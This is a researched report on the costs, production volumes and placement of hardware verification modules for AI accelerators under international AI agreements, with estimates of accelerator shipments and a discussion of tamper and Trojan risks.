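# Producing verification modules for the world's AI accelerators: volumes, costs and fabrication arrangements

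## What a verification module is and how chips are made

A verification module is a small electronic device that attaches to an AI accelerator, a server or a network link and produces evidence of how the owner has used that hardware. An accelerator is a packaged data-center chip for AI computation, such as an Nvidia GPU, a Google TPU or a Huawei Ascend. Researchers have proposed that states use verification modules to check each other's compliance with an international agreement on AI. Such an agreement might cap the computation used to train a single model, or bar the release of powerful models until they pass certain safety tests.

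If the agreement covered every large data center, the parties would need many modules, and a plant would have to make the chips inside them. The cost depends on how many modules the parties order, how complicated the chip is, and what they do to convince each other that nobody has altered it.

### Why rival states might want one

States that compete over AI face a familiar arms control problem. Each may prefer that both hold back, but a state that holds back alone loses ground. Baker, Kulp and colleagues expect that states may refuse to limit their own AI work unless they can trust that others are doing the same (*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, RAND working paper, 2025). Better verification can make more agreements possible. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, give the example of the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which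 became possible after new ways of verifying missiles gave negotiators more options. They call the party that tries to show its compliance the prover and the party that examines the evidence the verifier. Under an agreement between rivals, each state may have to be both.

Inspectors could read the prover's logs, but those logs would expose its models, data and perhaps military work. A neutral body could read them and report only whether the prover had complied. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, doubt that all the parties would give any existing body such access. A device that both sides have examined could do this job instead.

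That moves the problem of trust into the device's own chips. The verifier has to worry that the prover altered a chip to sign false reports, and the prover has to worry that the verifier altered it to leak secrets or to shut down a data center in a crisis. Engineers call a hidden malicious change to a circuit a hardware Trojan. *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025), from the US standards institute NIST, says the risk of Trojans is concentrated in the early stages of design and manufacturing, before the finished chip reaches anyone who might inspect it. HiPEAC, a European network of computing researchers, says nobody has conclusively documented a hardware Trojan in practice, although subtle modifications are possible with basic tools. That record might reassure an ordinary customer, but it is less reassuring to a state because a successful Trojan goes unnoticed.

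Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, reviewed the available countermeasures from design through manufacturing and concluded that no single one gives enough protection. So the identity of the manufacturer, and the right to watch it at work, matter to both sides and belong in the price. (Some researchers would rather do without a jointly trusted chip altogether.)

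### The FlexHEG proposal

One concrete design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. David "davidad" Dalrymple originated the concept, and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency commissioned a three-part report on it. The first part, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), describes two components. The guarantee processor, which is small and general-purpose, sits between the accelerator and the rest of the world and can read the data and instructions passing in both directions. A tamper-resistant enclosure surrounds the guarantee processor, the accelerator and the accelerator's memory.

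Suppose an agreement caps the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The guarantee processor on each accelerator counts the operations, and the processors across a cluster exchange authenticated messages to combine their counts. They then sign a statement that training took fewer operations than the cap. The verifier learns that the statement is true without seeing the model or the exact count. If someone tries to open the enclosure, a tamper-detection circuit erases the private key that the device needs to sign statements the verifier would accept. An optional version also ruins the accelerator by blowing microscopic fuses on it.

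How strong the enclosure must be depends on whether the promise concerns past or future use of the accelerator. Petrie and Aarne argue that, to check past use, it is enough that nobody could tamper with a large number of devices unnoticed. A promise about future use requires a stronger enclosure, which must disable the accelerator before an attacker gets around the rules.

The proposal also includes several ways to make the processor itself trustworthy. The processor's design would be open source, so that inspectors could scan randomly chosen chips and compare them with the published layout. A device could also contain processors from several manufacturers, run the same instructions on each and compare the results, so that two uncorrupted chips could outvote a corrupted third. Using three manufacturers would be expensive, because every module would need three processor chips and there would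 probably be three sets of preparatory costs.

None of this can be ordered yet. Petrie and Aarne think that state attackers can likely defeat the best current enclosures, though they find the cost per device hard to estimate. Baker and colleagues say that many verification technologies, considered more broadly, are still unbuilt or have never faced a serious attack.

### Separate modules and built-in features

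A chip designer could instead build the monitoring functions into the accelerator, which would add little silicon. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari 2026) describes one proposal for spreading 10,000 security blocks across a chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would use less than 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors on an Nvidia H100. Signals that never leave the chip are also much harder to falsify.

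Building verification features into accelerators would be slow and would depend on the accelerators' manufacturers. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that adding the features to all the leading designs would take one to four years, and that older accelerators would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to drop out of frontier AI development, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day a manufacturer begins work. Accelerators already in data centers would never get the features. Because most accelerator designs are trade secrets, a foreign verifier would also have difficulty auditing the built-in version.

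A separate module avoids much of this, because it connects to the accelerator from outside. It could go into a spare expansion slot on the server. It could also replace a part that technicians can already swap, such as the network card or the board that manages the server. Amazon, for instance, fits its own network cards to Nvidia's 72-GPU rack systems. The same module could serve accelerators from different makers, and a third party could produce it. (How many accelerators can share one module depends on where in the data center it sits.)

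Petrie and Aarne warn that a retrofitted device may be easier for an attacker to disconnect from its accelerator than a built-in one, and may need extra security in its own supply chain. A module in an expansion slot also does not enclose the accelerator, so a tamper-resistant box around it would be an expense beyond the chip itself.

### Two reference designs

The detailed specification of such a module is not yet settled. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Hardware AI Governance Lab* expects to release its first design profile in late 2026. Pricing a module therefore requires assuming a chip size, and two assumed designs cover a reasonable range.

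The small module is a 25 mm² security chip, 5 mm on a side. Comparable products exist. Fraunhofer IIS, a German research institute, describes a security core with encryption, hashing, digital signatures that should withstand quantum computers, and a random number generator. It also lists secure key storage and secure boot (a check that a device starts only with approved software) as essential for such a chip. On an accelerator, the small module could hold a secret key, read simple sensors such as a power meter, and sign and time-stamp a record of the readings. It would not have access to the data that accelerators send each other, so its evidence about a training run spread over thousands of chips would be indirect.

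The large module is a 100 mm² chip, 10 mm on a side, that does all of this and also inspects network traffic. Inspecting traffic requires high-speed connections, memory to buffer the data, and circuits that hash or encrypt at the full speed of the link. Petrie and Aarne estimate the share of an H100's own computing capacity needed to encrypt its traffic, at roughly 75 operations per byte. The link to the broader network, which carries 128 gigabytes a second, would take about 0.5%. The links between neighboring accelerators would take about 3%, and the accelerator's memory about 11%. Purpose-built circuits would encrypt more efficiently, but the differences in load explain why the large module inspects network traffic and not memory traffic.

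### From design to packaged chip

Designing chips and manufacturing them are separate industries. The Council for Science and Technology (CST), which advises the British government, compares the designer to an architect and the manufacturer to a building firm. It estimates that designing a leading-edge chip costs $50–100 million and building a new manufacturing plant, or fab, costs about $20 billion. A verification module is a far simpler chip, but it goes through the same stages of design and manufacture.

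**Design.** Engineers write a description of what the circuit should do. Software translates it into logic gates and then into a layout, which is a drawing of every layer of the chip. Most teams license some ready-made blocks from other firms, and a dishonest supplier could hide a Trojan in one. Open tools make the process easier to inspect. RISC-V International's *Research Consortium sets Standards in the Field of Open Source Hardware* reports that a consortium used them to define, design and manufacture a prototype security chip within two years.

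**Mask set.** A mask is a plate that carries the pattern for one layer of the chip, and a full mask set may contain dozens of them. A set works for one design on one manufacturing process, so the customer pays for it once and pays again after any substantial change. Generations of processes are called process nodes and are labeled in nanometers (nm). Nodes with smaller numbers fit more transistors in the same area, but their masks and wafers are more expensive. This report calls nodes of 28 nm and older mature. A customer can avoid buying a whole set for a prototype by joining a shuttle run, in which the plant puts many customers' designs on one shared mask set and each customer receives only a few chips.

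**Wafer processing.** The plant starts with a wafer, a polished disc of silicon usually 300 mm across. It coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film, projects the pattern of one mask repeatedly across the surface, and then etches away material or implants impurities where the pattern allows. It repeats this cycle layer by layer, typically over two or three months. The result is a grid of identical chips, called dies. A saboteur at this stage could alter the implanted impurities without changing the wiring, so a picture of the wiring would look normal.

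**Testing.** A machine touches fine needles to the contacts of each die and tests it electrically. Yield is the share of dies that work, so if 900 of a wafer's 1,000 dies pass, the yield is 90%. The customer in effect pays for the other 100. Yields are lower for large dies than for small ones, because a speck of dust that ruins a large die wastes more of the wafer. The tests are designed to find manufacturing faults, so a die containing a Trojan that stays inactive until a secret trigger would pass.

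**Cutting and packaging.** A saw separates the dies. Another plant, often in another country, mounts each good die on a base with electrical contacts, seals it and tests it again. For a security chip, someone must also load or generate its secret keys. A saboteur could swap the genuine die for another at this stage. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) lists die substitution alongside tainted design blocks and altered impurities, and notes that no update can repair any of them once the chip is in use. Supervising only the wafer plant would therefore leave design and packaging open to tampering.

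### What a module costs

No published study appears to estimate the cost of producing modules for all the world's accelerators, though an unpublished one may exist in government or industry. The available figures are for prototypes. In *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2024), Petrie, Aarne and colleagues planned a proof of concept built from off-the-shelf parts for under $5,000 a unit, most of it for the AI processor. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration of their network device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a taxonomy of verification and enforcement mechanisms, covers only technical feasibility. Ansari criticizes policy proposals for invoking such hardware without asking what it would cost, but his own ratings measure technical readiness rather than cost.

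An estimate therefore has to start from the way chip costs behave. The design, the masks and the qualification tests cost the same whether the plant then makes a hundred chips or a hundred million. These are fixed costs. Wafers, testing and packaging add a unit cost for every further module. This gives

cost per module = fixed cost ÷ number made + unit cost

Take a fixed cost of $10 million and a unit cost of $5, two round numbers chosen for illustration.

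| Modules made | Fixed cost per module | Unit cost | Cost per module | Total bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $1,000 | $5 | $1,005 | $10.05 million |
| 1 million | $10 | $5 | $15 | $15 million |
| 20 million | $0.50 | $5 | $5.50 | $110 million |

The fixed cost per module equals the unit cost at 2 million modules, which is the total fixed cost divided by the unit cost. Below that number, preparatory work makes up most of the price, and above it, wafers and packages do. A second $10 million of fixed cost, for example to qualify another plant, would add $1,000 to the price of each module if 10,000 were made, but 50 cents if 20 million were made. The fixed cost is spread over all the modules made while the design stays in production, so making 10,000 a year for four years spreads it over 40,000 modules and brings the price down to $255.

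Whether $1,005 is too much for a module depends on the value of the equipment it protects. Petrie and Aarne guess that data-center owners would tolerate a 1–2% increase in cost in ordinary circumstances, 5% if regulation required it, and 20% with high-level political support. A $1,005 module would therefore be tolerable only on equipment worth at least $100,500 at a 1% limit, $20,100 at 5%, and $5,025 at 20%. A $5.50 module meets the 1% limit on equipment worth $550, though that price excludes an enclosure and installation.

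## How many AI accelerators are shipped and installed

Chipmakers shipped about 10 million AI accelerators in 2025. By mid-2026 they had shipped about 27 million since the start of 2022, and roughly 24 million of those were probably running in data centers. These figures are estimates because most chipmakers report revenue rather than the number of chips they sell.

The best public source is *AI Chip Sales*, a database in which the research organization Epoch AI estimates quarterly sales of each leading accelerator. Epoch AI counts packages, as does this section, but chipmakers sometimes count the dies inside them. In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced shipments of 6 million GPUs of the Blackwell generation, which Nvidia introduced in late 2024. Huang was counting dies, and each Blackwell package holds two, so Epoch AI reads his figure as 3 million accelerators.

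### Nvidia: revenue divided by price

Epoch estimates how many chips Nvidia sells from the data-center computing revenue that Nvidia reports every quarter, which came to $111 billion in the nine months to October 2025. It subtracts a few percent for software and cloud services, then splits the rest among chip models, mostly using remarks that Nvidia's managers make when they present results. For example, they said Blackwell made up nearly 70% of computing revenue in the quarter ending in April 2025. Epoch then divides each model's revenue by an estimated average price.

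Analysts estimate that Nvidia's 2024 revenue from the H20, a weakened chip it designed for the Chinese market, was just over $12 billion. They put the price at about $12,000 per chip, which implies that Nvidia sold about 1 million. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates for that year add up to 963,000.

The chip count depends heavily on the assumed price. Epoch estimates that Nvidia earned about $126 billion from the Hopper-generation H100 and H200. That is 4.2 million chips at $30,000 each, or 5 million at $25,000.

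Huang said that Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hopper GPUs and, after the correction for dies, 3 million Blackwell GPUs by October 2025, excluding China. Epoch's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. Its Blackwell figure is about 15% too low and its Hopper figure is too high, but the combined total, which matters more than the split for counting modules, is within 3% of Huang's.

### Weaker evidence for the other makers

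**Google** designs its own TPUs and buys them through the chip company Broadcom. Broadcom earned about $20 billion from AI chips in its 2025 financial year, including roughly $13 billion from custom accelerators. Epoch attributes about $12 billion to Google. It estimates the price of each TPU by adding up the manufacturing cost and applying a profit margin of around 60% for Broadcom, which gives about $4,100 for a TPU v6e and $12,000 for the newer v7. One research firm puts the v7 at $8,000, and at that price the same spending would buy 50% more chips.

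Estimates made with such methods can be far off. Epoch AI first estimated that Amazon had 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, based partly on satellite images of two large data centers. That was 1.8 times the 1.4 million that Amazon disclosed in February 2026, and Epoch AI cut its estimate the next month.

**AMD** combines its AI accelerators with ordinary server processors in its quarterly accounts. Epoch estimates the share for each quarter, starting from AMD's statement that accelerator sales exceeded $5 billion in 2024.

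**Huawei** publishes no usable figures, so Epoch combines the estimates of outside analysts.

Most of Epoch's 90% intervals for a single chip model in a single quarter span a factor of about two, or 1.5 times in either direction from the central estimate. Totals over a year and several models should be more accurate, provided the errors are not all in the same direction.

### H100-equivalents are not chips

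Most published totals measure computing power instead of the number of devices, usually in H100-equivalents. Epoch calculates a chip's H100-equivalents by dividing its peak rate of 8-bit operations (low-precision arithmetic common in AI) by that of an Nvidia H100. One TPU v7 counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents and one Nvidia B300 as about 2.5. Older and cheaper chips count for much less than one: about 0.3 for Nvidia's A100, 0.2 for Google's TPU v5e and 0.15 for Nvidia's H20.

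Journalists often drop the distinction between H100-equivalents and physical GPUs. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* put the world's AI computing capacity at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. In one passage, Business Today's *Hidden AI cost* reported this as 17.1 million GPUs.

In January 2026 Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* reported that world capacity had passed 15 million H100-equivalents. The rows of the table that Epoch published later that month add up to about 20.7 million chips and 18.1 million H100-equivalents, so the average chip was worth 0.87 of an H100. At that rate, 15 million H100-equivalents is about 17 million chips. The newest chips each count as two or more H100s, but weaker chips bring the average down. Google's TPU v5e and Nvidia's H20 together made up 3.9 million of the chips but only 0.7 million of the H100-equivalents.

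A verification module costs as much for a slow accelerator as for a fast one. An order based on the January headline figure would have included too few modules.

### Shipments by maker

The most recent four quarters with enough data to count chips by maker are those of 2025. Epoch's unit counts are complete through September. For October to December, Voronoi's *Ranked The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* gives sales of 2.96 million H100-equivalents for Nvidia, 976,000 for Google and 226,000 for AMD. The estimates below convert these to chips at 2.4 H100-equivalents per chip for Nvidia, 1.07 for Google and 1.8 for AMD, the averages in Epoch's most recent data for each company. Amazon's row uses Epoch's corrected figures. The rows for Huawei and Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer, use Epoch's annual estimates.

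| Maker | Chips shipped in 2025 (millions) | Range (millions) | H100-equivalents in 2025 (millions) | Chips shipped 2022–2025 (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 4.5 | 3.8–5.3 | 8.9 | 10.4 |
| Google | 3.0 | 2.2–3.9 | 2.8 | 6.3 |
| Amazon | 1.1 | 1.0–1.3 | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| Huawei | 0.8 | 0.2–1.0 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| AMD | 0.4 | 0.3–0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Cambricon | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.1 |
| **Total** | **9.9** | **7.6–12.2** | **13.8** | **21.0** |

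(Rounding explains why some columns do not add up exactly.)

The ranges for Nvidia, Google and AMD are sums of Epoch's intervals for each chip and quarter. Amazon's upper figure includes 180,000 Trainium3 chips, which Morgan Stanley forecast for 2025 and Epoch leaves out. Huawei's range runs from the lowest published estimate to the top of Epoch's interval. The range for the total assumes that the estimates for all makers are wrong in the same direction, so the real uncertainty is probably narrower.

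The central figure for Google's chip count may be somewhat high. If Google switched to the TPU v7 quickly at the end of the year, its 976,000 H100-equivalents came from fewer chips.

### From chips shipped to chips installed

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that chipmakers had sold 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 but that only 16 million were operating, assuming chips start running one quarter after they are sold. On the same assumption, about 18 million physical chips were running at that point, since the 2.8 million shipped in the last quarter would not have started.

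The Russian article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) reports Epoch's finding that the 8-bit capacity of all chips sold grew 2.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026. Epoch's mid-2025 figures, with the one for Amazon corrected, add up to about 12.2 million H100-equivalents. Multiplying by 2.6 gives 31.7 million for mid-2026, 11.3 million more than at the end of 2025.

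Converting that increase into a number of chips requires a guess at the average chip's computing power, which was 1.6 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025 and rising. If the average was 2, the first half of 2026 added about 5.6 million chips, for a total of 27 million since 2022. Subtracting one quarter's shipments leaves 24 million installed. H100-equivalents now overstate the number of devices, and the gap will widen as newer chips replace older ones.

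### What the count leaves out

Epoch does not track every maker. It leaves out Meta's MTIA, Microsoft's Maia, Intel's Gaudi, and chips from start-ups such as Cerebras and Groq. Epoch thinks these together make up less than 10% of world computing power. Their share of devices could be higher, because Meta disclosed in March 2026 that it had deployed "hundreds of thousands" of MTIA chips, and most of them are probably early models with a small fraction of an H100's power. Custom chips are becoming more common. Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4* reports that Broadcom is increasing shipments of chips for both OpenAI and Meta.

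Epoch's data begin in 2022 for Nvidia, late 2022 for Google and 2024 for most of the others. Earlier chips are missing, but many will have left service before any agreement could take effect. Epoch does not subtract retired chips from its totals, and it puts the typical lifespan of an accelerator at three to six years. Only 3.2 million of the 21 million chips in the table shipped before 2024, so retirements have little effect on today's stock, but they will matter more by 2028.

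Smuggling affects the location of chips more than their total number, since Nvidia's revenue includes a GPU wherever it ends up. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* describes this gap as consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. At $25,000 to $43,000 per accelerator, the $3.2 billion difference represents at most 75,000 to 130,000 accelerators, or about 1% of world shipments in 2025. That number has little effect on a cost estimate but matters a great deal for inspection, because nobody would attach a module to an undeclared accelerator.

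### China's production

Estimates of Huawei's 2025 output differ by a factor of four. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, projected about 805,000 Ascend accelerators, the brokerage Bernstein projected 700,000, and the US Commerce Department said 200,000. Epoch suspects that the Commerce figure covers only chips made entirely within China, because Huawei used dies from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and imported memory until the US tightened its export controls. Epoch uses an estimate of 800,000, largely because SemiAnalysis gives the most detail.

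Cambricon's shipments are easier to count because the company publishes sales volumes. Excluding small chips for other uses, Epoch estimates that it sold about 110,000 accelerators in 2025. Bloomberg has reported that Cambricon was aiming for 500,000 in 2026, and that Huawei planned to double its output of the Ascend 910C, its main model.

The total stock in China is even harder to estimate. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated it from the supply of chips and from the needs of Chinese AI models, and both methods gave about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. That figure includes smuggled chips and foreign chips that Chinese companies use remotely, and it is meant to be accurate only to within a factor of ten. Chip Briefing's *Weekly* quotes a much lower New York Times figure of 1.16 million for Chinese companies at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, about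 10% of the computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in China. That share of mid-2026 capacity would be about 3 million H100-equivalents, closer to ChinaTalk's estimate.

Many of these chips are less powerful than Western ones. Huawei's 910B counts as about a third of an H100 and Cambricon's main chip as a quarter. China's share of the world's modules would therefore be larger than its share of computing power.

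### Why units grow more slowly than computing power

Epoch AI fitted a trend to quarterly sales from 2022 to 2025 and found that computing power was growing about 3.3 times a year, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. In a newer analysis, it estimates that computing power grew roughly 6 times in 2023 and has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024.

The number of chips has grown far more slowly.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
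|---|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents shipped (millions) | 5.1 | 13.8 | 2.7 times |
| Chips shipped (millions) | 7.9 | 9.9 | 1.25 times |
| H100-equivalents per chip | 0.65 | 1.4 | 2.1 times |

(These are estimates from Epoch's quarterly data, with Amazon corrected. The 2024 figures include 600,000 older Amazon chips, the midpoint of Epoch's range of 200,000 to 1 million.)

Most of the growth in computing power came from better chips. In 2025 Nvidia replaced Hopper GPUs with Blackwell GPUs that do about 2.5 times as much work, and Google replaced the TPU v5e with a chip almost five times as powerful.

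Epoch estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with a combined capacity of 2 million H100-equivalents. A year earlier it had shipped about 780,000, with a capacity of 0.8 million. The computing power shipped per quarter rose 2.5 times, while the number of chips hardly changed.

Nvidia's unit sales are still growing. Blackwell made up half the peak capacity of all chips sold by mid-2026, which corresponds to about 6.3 million Blackwell GPUs. About 3.4 million of those had shipped by the end of 2025, so Nvidia must have shipped around 2.9 million in the first half of 2026, compared with 4.5 million GPUs of all kinds in the whole of 2025.

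### What limits future shipments

Newer accelerators use more memory and advanced packaging capacity, both of which are in short supply. An accelerator's dies sit beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory on a shared base, and TSMC does much of this packaging with a process called CoWoS. The H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory and its successor, the H200, has 141. The B300 has about 100 gigabytes more than its predecessor, the B200. If memory makers raised their output by 50% but each accelerator also needed 50% more memory, there would be enough memory for only the same number of accelerators as before. Larger packages limit shipments in a similar way, because each one takes up more of a production line.

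Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, names logic chips, memory and power as the three bottlenecks to scaling AI compute (Patel, in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*). He is not very worried about power in the United States, but expects that by 2030 the main constraint will be ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines.

Demand looks strong enough for factories to sell all the accelerators they can make. Chip Briefing reports that the research firm IDC expects annual investment in AI infrastructure to rise from $318 billion in 2025 to over $1 trillion by 2029, or about 33% a year. At that rate, shipments would reach about 23 million in 2028 if the cost per accelerator stayed the same, and fewer if accelerators became more expensive.

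CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports a Broadcom arrangement to finance more than 20 gigawatts of computing for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028. A TPU v7 draws up to 960 watts, and a data center uses about twice as much power as its accelerators do. If the 20 gigawatts covers whole data centers of similar chips, it would power roughly 10 million of them.

Some TPU forecasts are much higher. Rallies' *DRAM Demand to Surge 27%, TPU Shipments May Exceed 35M Units* cites unnamed analysts who expect 4.3 million TPUs in 2026 and more than 35 million by 2028. The bank UBS predicted 3.7 million for 2026, according to MEXC's *The AI Chip War Heats Up* (2026). Epoch's estimates for the second and third quarters of 2026 total only 1.3 million, so even the UBS figure would require 2.4 million in the first and fourth quarters combined. The 35 million figure seems too poorly supported to use for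 planning.

Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, cite Epoch for about 20 million AI chips in data centers today and about 200 million by the end of 2028. Both numbers are probably H100-equivalents rather than counts of physical chips. Epoch's H100-equivalent total for the end of 2025 is 20 million, and the article's nine-month doubling time is Epoch's growth rate for computing power.

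### Three cases to 2028

All three cases start from shipments of 12.4 million chips in 2026, 25% more than in 2025. Reaching that total would require shipping about 6.8 million in the second half of the year, after 5.6 million in the first.

In the low case, shipments stay at that level because larger accelerators absorb all the growth in memory and packaging. In the middle case, they keep growing 25% a year. In the high case, they grow 60% a year from 2027. That is how fast the number of chips in leading AI supercomputers has grown, according to a 2025 study by Pilz and colleagues cited in Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape*.

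The installed stock is everything shipped since 2022, minus retired chips and the last quarter's deliveries. Accelerators last four years in the low case, five in the middle case and six in the high case.

| Case (estimates, millions of chips) | Shipped in 2026 | Shipped in 2027 | Shipped in 2028 | Installed at end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 12 | 12 | 12 | 44 |
| Middle | 12 | 15 | 19 | 60 |
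| High | 12 | 20 | 32 | 76 |

The installed stock at the end of 2026 comes to about 30 million in every case.

The middle case fits the forecast of 200 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2028 if the average new chip is worth about 4 H100-equivalents. If sales of computing power keep growing 2.5-fold each year, the average chip shipped in 2028 would have to be worth about 11 H100-equivalents in the middle case and 7 in the high case, compared with 1.4 in 2025. Unless chips improve enough to reach 11, the number shipped would have to be nearer the high case. Epoch sees some signs that growth is slowing, but they are not statistically significant.

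Errors in the 2025 count carry through to every figure in the table and could raise or lower each one by up to a quarter.

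## How many modules the accelerators would need

The roughly 24 million accelerators now running could need more than 24 million verification modules or fewer than 20,000, depending on where in the data center the modules sit. A module beside each accelerator can observe the computation as it happens, while one on the cables linking the data center to the outside world observes only the data entering and leaving but can serve a thousand or more accelerators.

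Accelerators that work on the same model exchange far more data with each other inside the building than they do with users. A network tap is a device that copies traffic without interrupting it. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (Cankaya, 2026) finds that taps become more expensive and technically harder the deeper they reach into the internal network.

### From the accelerator to the pod

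Petrie and colleagues place one guarantee processor next to each accelerator. A module there could read the accelerator's memory, the instructions it receives, its network traffic and its power draw. Petrie and Aarne suggest combining several of these sources, because a cheater would then have to falsify all of them. The modules also have to pool their records, because each accelerator in isolation appears to do ordinary matrix multiplications, which reveal little about the model. If a retrofitted module sits in an expansion slot, its requests for memory contents pass through other components, which a sophisticated attacker might cause to return false data.

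Several accelerators could share a module and an enclosure. Petrie and Aarne expect larger enclosures to be quicker to design, especially if they match a standard server tray or rack. But the more accelerators an enclosure holds, the sooner one needs repair, and an attacker who defeats the enclosure gets access to all of them. The owner could include spare accelerators so that a failure doesn't require opening the enclosure. Spares are easier to use in Nvidia's 72-GPU NVL72 rack than in Google's TPU systems, where the chips are connected in a grid and one failed chip disrupts the routing.

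Replacing each network card with a module gives a similar ratio. *AI Fabric Reference Design*, from the networking company IP Infusion, has eight GPUs per server and one card per GPU for the network between servers. The Dell server in Signal65's *Dell AMD Instinct Series GPU Cluster with Dell Networking* (2025) has ten cards for eight accelerators, which would mean 1.25 modules per accelerator. A module placed there observes everything that passes between servers, and it may also be able to read the accelerator's memory. It doesn't observe traffic on the direct links between neighboring accelerators, which on an H100 carry up to 900 gigabytes a second, compared with 128 on the route to the wider network. The big cloud companies have also built their own systems for managing and encrypting network traffic, and Petrie and Aarne think replacing those would be possible but costly.

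Installing one module per eight-accelerator server, instead of one per accelerator, cuts the number needed to an eighth. The natural place for the module is the server's management board, which already measures power use. However, the board is not on the main data path, so its readings are easier to fake. In the NVL72, each tray holds four GPUs, so one module per tray cuts the number to a quarter.

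A server-level module could also restrict what the server does. Training a model across many servers requires far more communication between them than inference (running a finished model to answer requests). A device that caps a server's bandwidth might therefore block large-scale training without hindering inference. Amodo Design, an engineering firm, built a prototype for single trays in 2026. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, reports experiments in which bandwidth limits affected training and inference differently.

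Another option is to test what a server holds in memory. Cankaya's *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* (2026) describes a probe that requests a random piece of the data the prover claims is in memory and times the response. Reading from local memory takes roughly a tenth of a microsecond, while fetching the data from another server adds one or two microseconds. Cankaya considers one probe per server expensive, but expects one per group of directly linked accelerators to cost far less than the hardware it monitors. Nobody has yet shown that a probe on the network can distinguish one server's memory from another's.

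With one module per rack, the ratio falls to one module per 72 GPUs for an NVL72. The module captures traffic between racks but not within them. The links within a rack are copper, and tapping an electrical signal is harder than splitting the light in a fiber with a piece of fused glass. Capturing traffic inside the rack would require modifying Nvidia's switch chips or inserting signal repeaters, which add about 60 nanoseconds at each step. Cankaya expects either approach to need at least a year before manufacturing could start. As racks with more GPUs arrive, more of the traffic will stay inside the rack, where the module misses it.

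A pod is a group of servers large enough to run a big model by itself. Cankaya uses a standard pod of 32 servers and 256 GPUs, which gives a ratio of one module per 256 GPUs. A tap on the pod's outside links captures the users' requests, the model's responses and any files the operator loads. Using figures that the Chinese company DeepSeek published for its own servers, he estimates that such a pod produces 385,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second. At 250 bytes each, that is under 1 gigabit a second, which an ordinary 10-gigabit network card could handle.

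Training is hard to check at the pod level because a large run spreads over many pods, and the links between them carry about 205 terabits a second per pod, which is infeasible to record in full. Cankaya proposes fitting a splitter to every fiber and having an optical switch choose one at random, so that the verifier records 0.01% of the traffic and the prover cannot predict which part. Cankaya estimates that this would cost about $25,000 per pod, or 0.2% of the pod's price. However, Google's largest pods have more than 9,000 TPUs, and an entire frontier training run could finish inside one without sending data over a monitored link.

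### A gateway for the whole site

Placing modules only on the links between a site and the outside world would require the fewest. In June 2026 Cankaya and colleagues published a design for such a gateway, for sites of about 100,000 accelerators or more, meant to stop the prover from getting the results of undeclared work out of the building.

The gateway sits just behind the point where the site removes the internet encryption, so it usually handles readable data. It first removes places where the prover could hide a message. Network packets contain fields with arbitrary values, such as port numbers, and their timing can also carry a signal. The gateway overwrites the arbitrary fields with random numbers, holds the packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule. Neither side may choose the random numbers alone, since it could use them to send hidden messages. Each side's device therefore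 commits to a number before it sees the other's, and the gateway combines the two.

A processor that the verifier supplies then computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of the data in each group of packets. Only the hashes go to the verifier. A splitter on the outgoing fiber gives the prover a copy of everything that leaves, so the prover can recompute the hashes and confirm that nothing else went out. Later the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the prover must send the matching data to a secure facility that reruns the computation. Checking 3,200 hashes would give a 96% chance of detecting misreporting of 0.1% of the records, however much traffic the site handles.

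Each side checks the other's devices from the outside, so neither has to trust a chip the other made. That would remove much of the reason to manufacture the modules jointly.

Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 100,000 GPUs, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, would send about 40 gigabytes (320 gigabits) a second. Cankaya's separate estimate for 200,000 GPUs is about 600 gigabits a second, nearly the same per GPU. He then allows for 100 times as much traffic and estimates that this would take about 150 FPGAs (chips whose circuits the customer configures after manufacture) and 300 optical transceivers, costing $885,000. xAI's Colossus 1 data center, which uses the same type of pod, cost about $9.3 billion. The 150 FPGAs work out to one for about every 1,300 accelerators, consistent with Cankaya and colleagues' suggestion that a real site might have one gateway device for every pod of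 several thousand TPUs.

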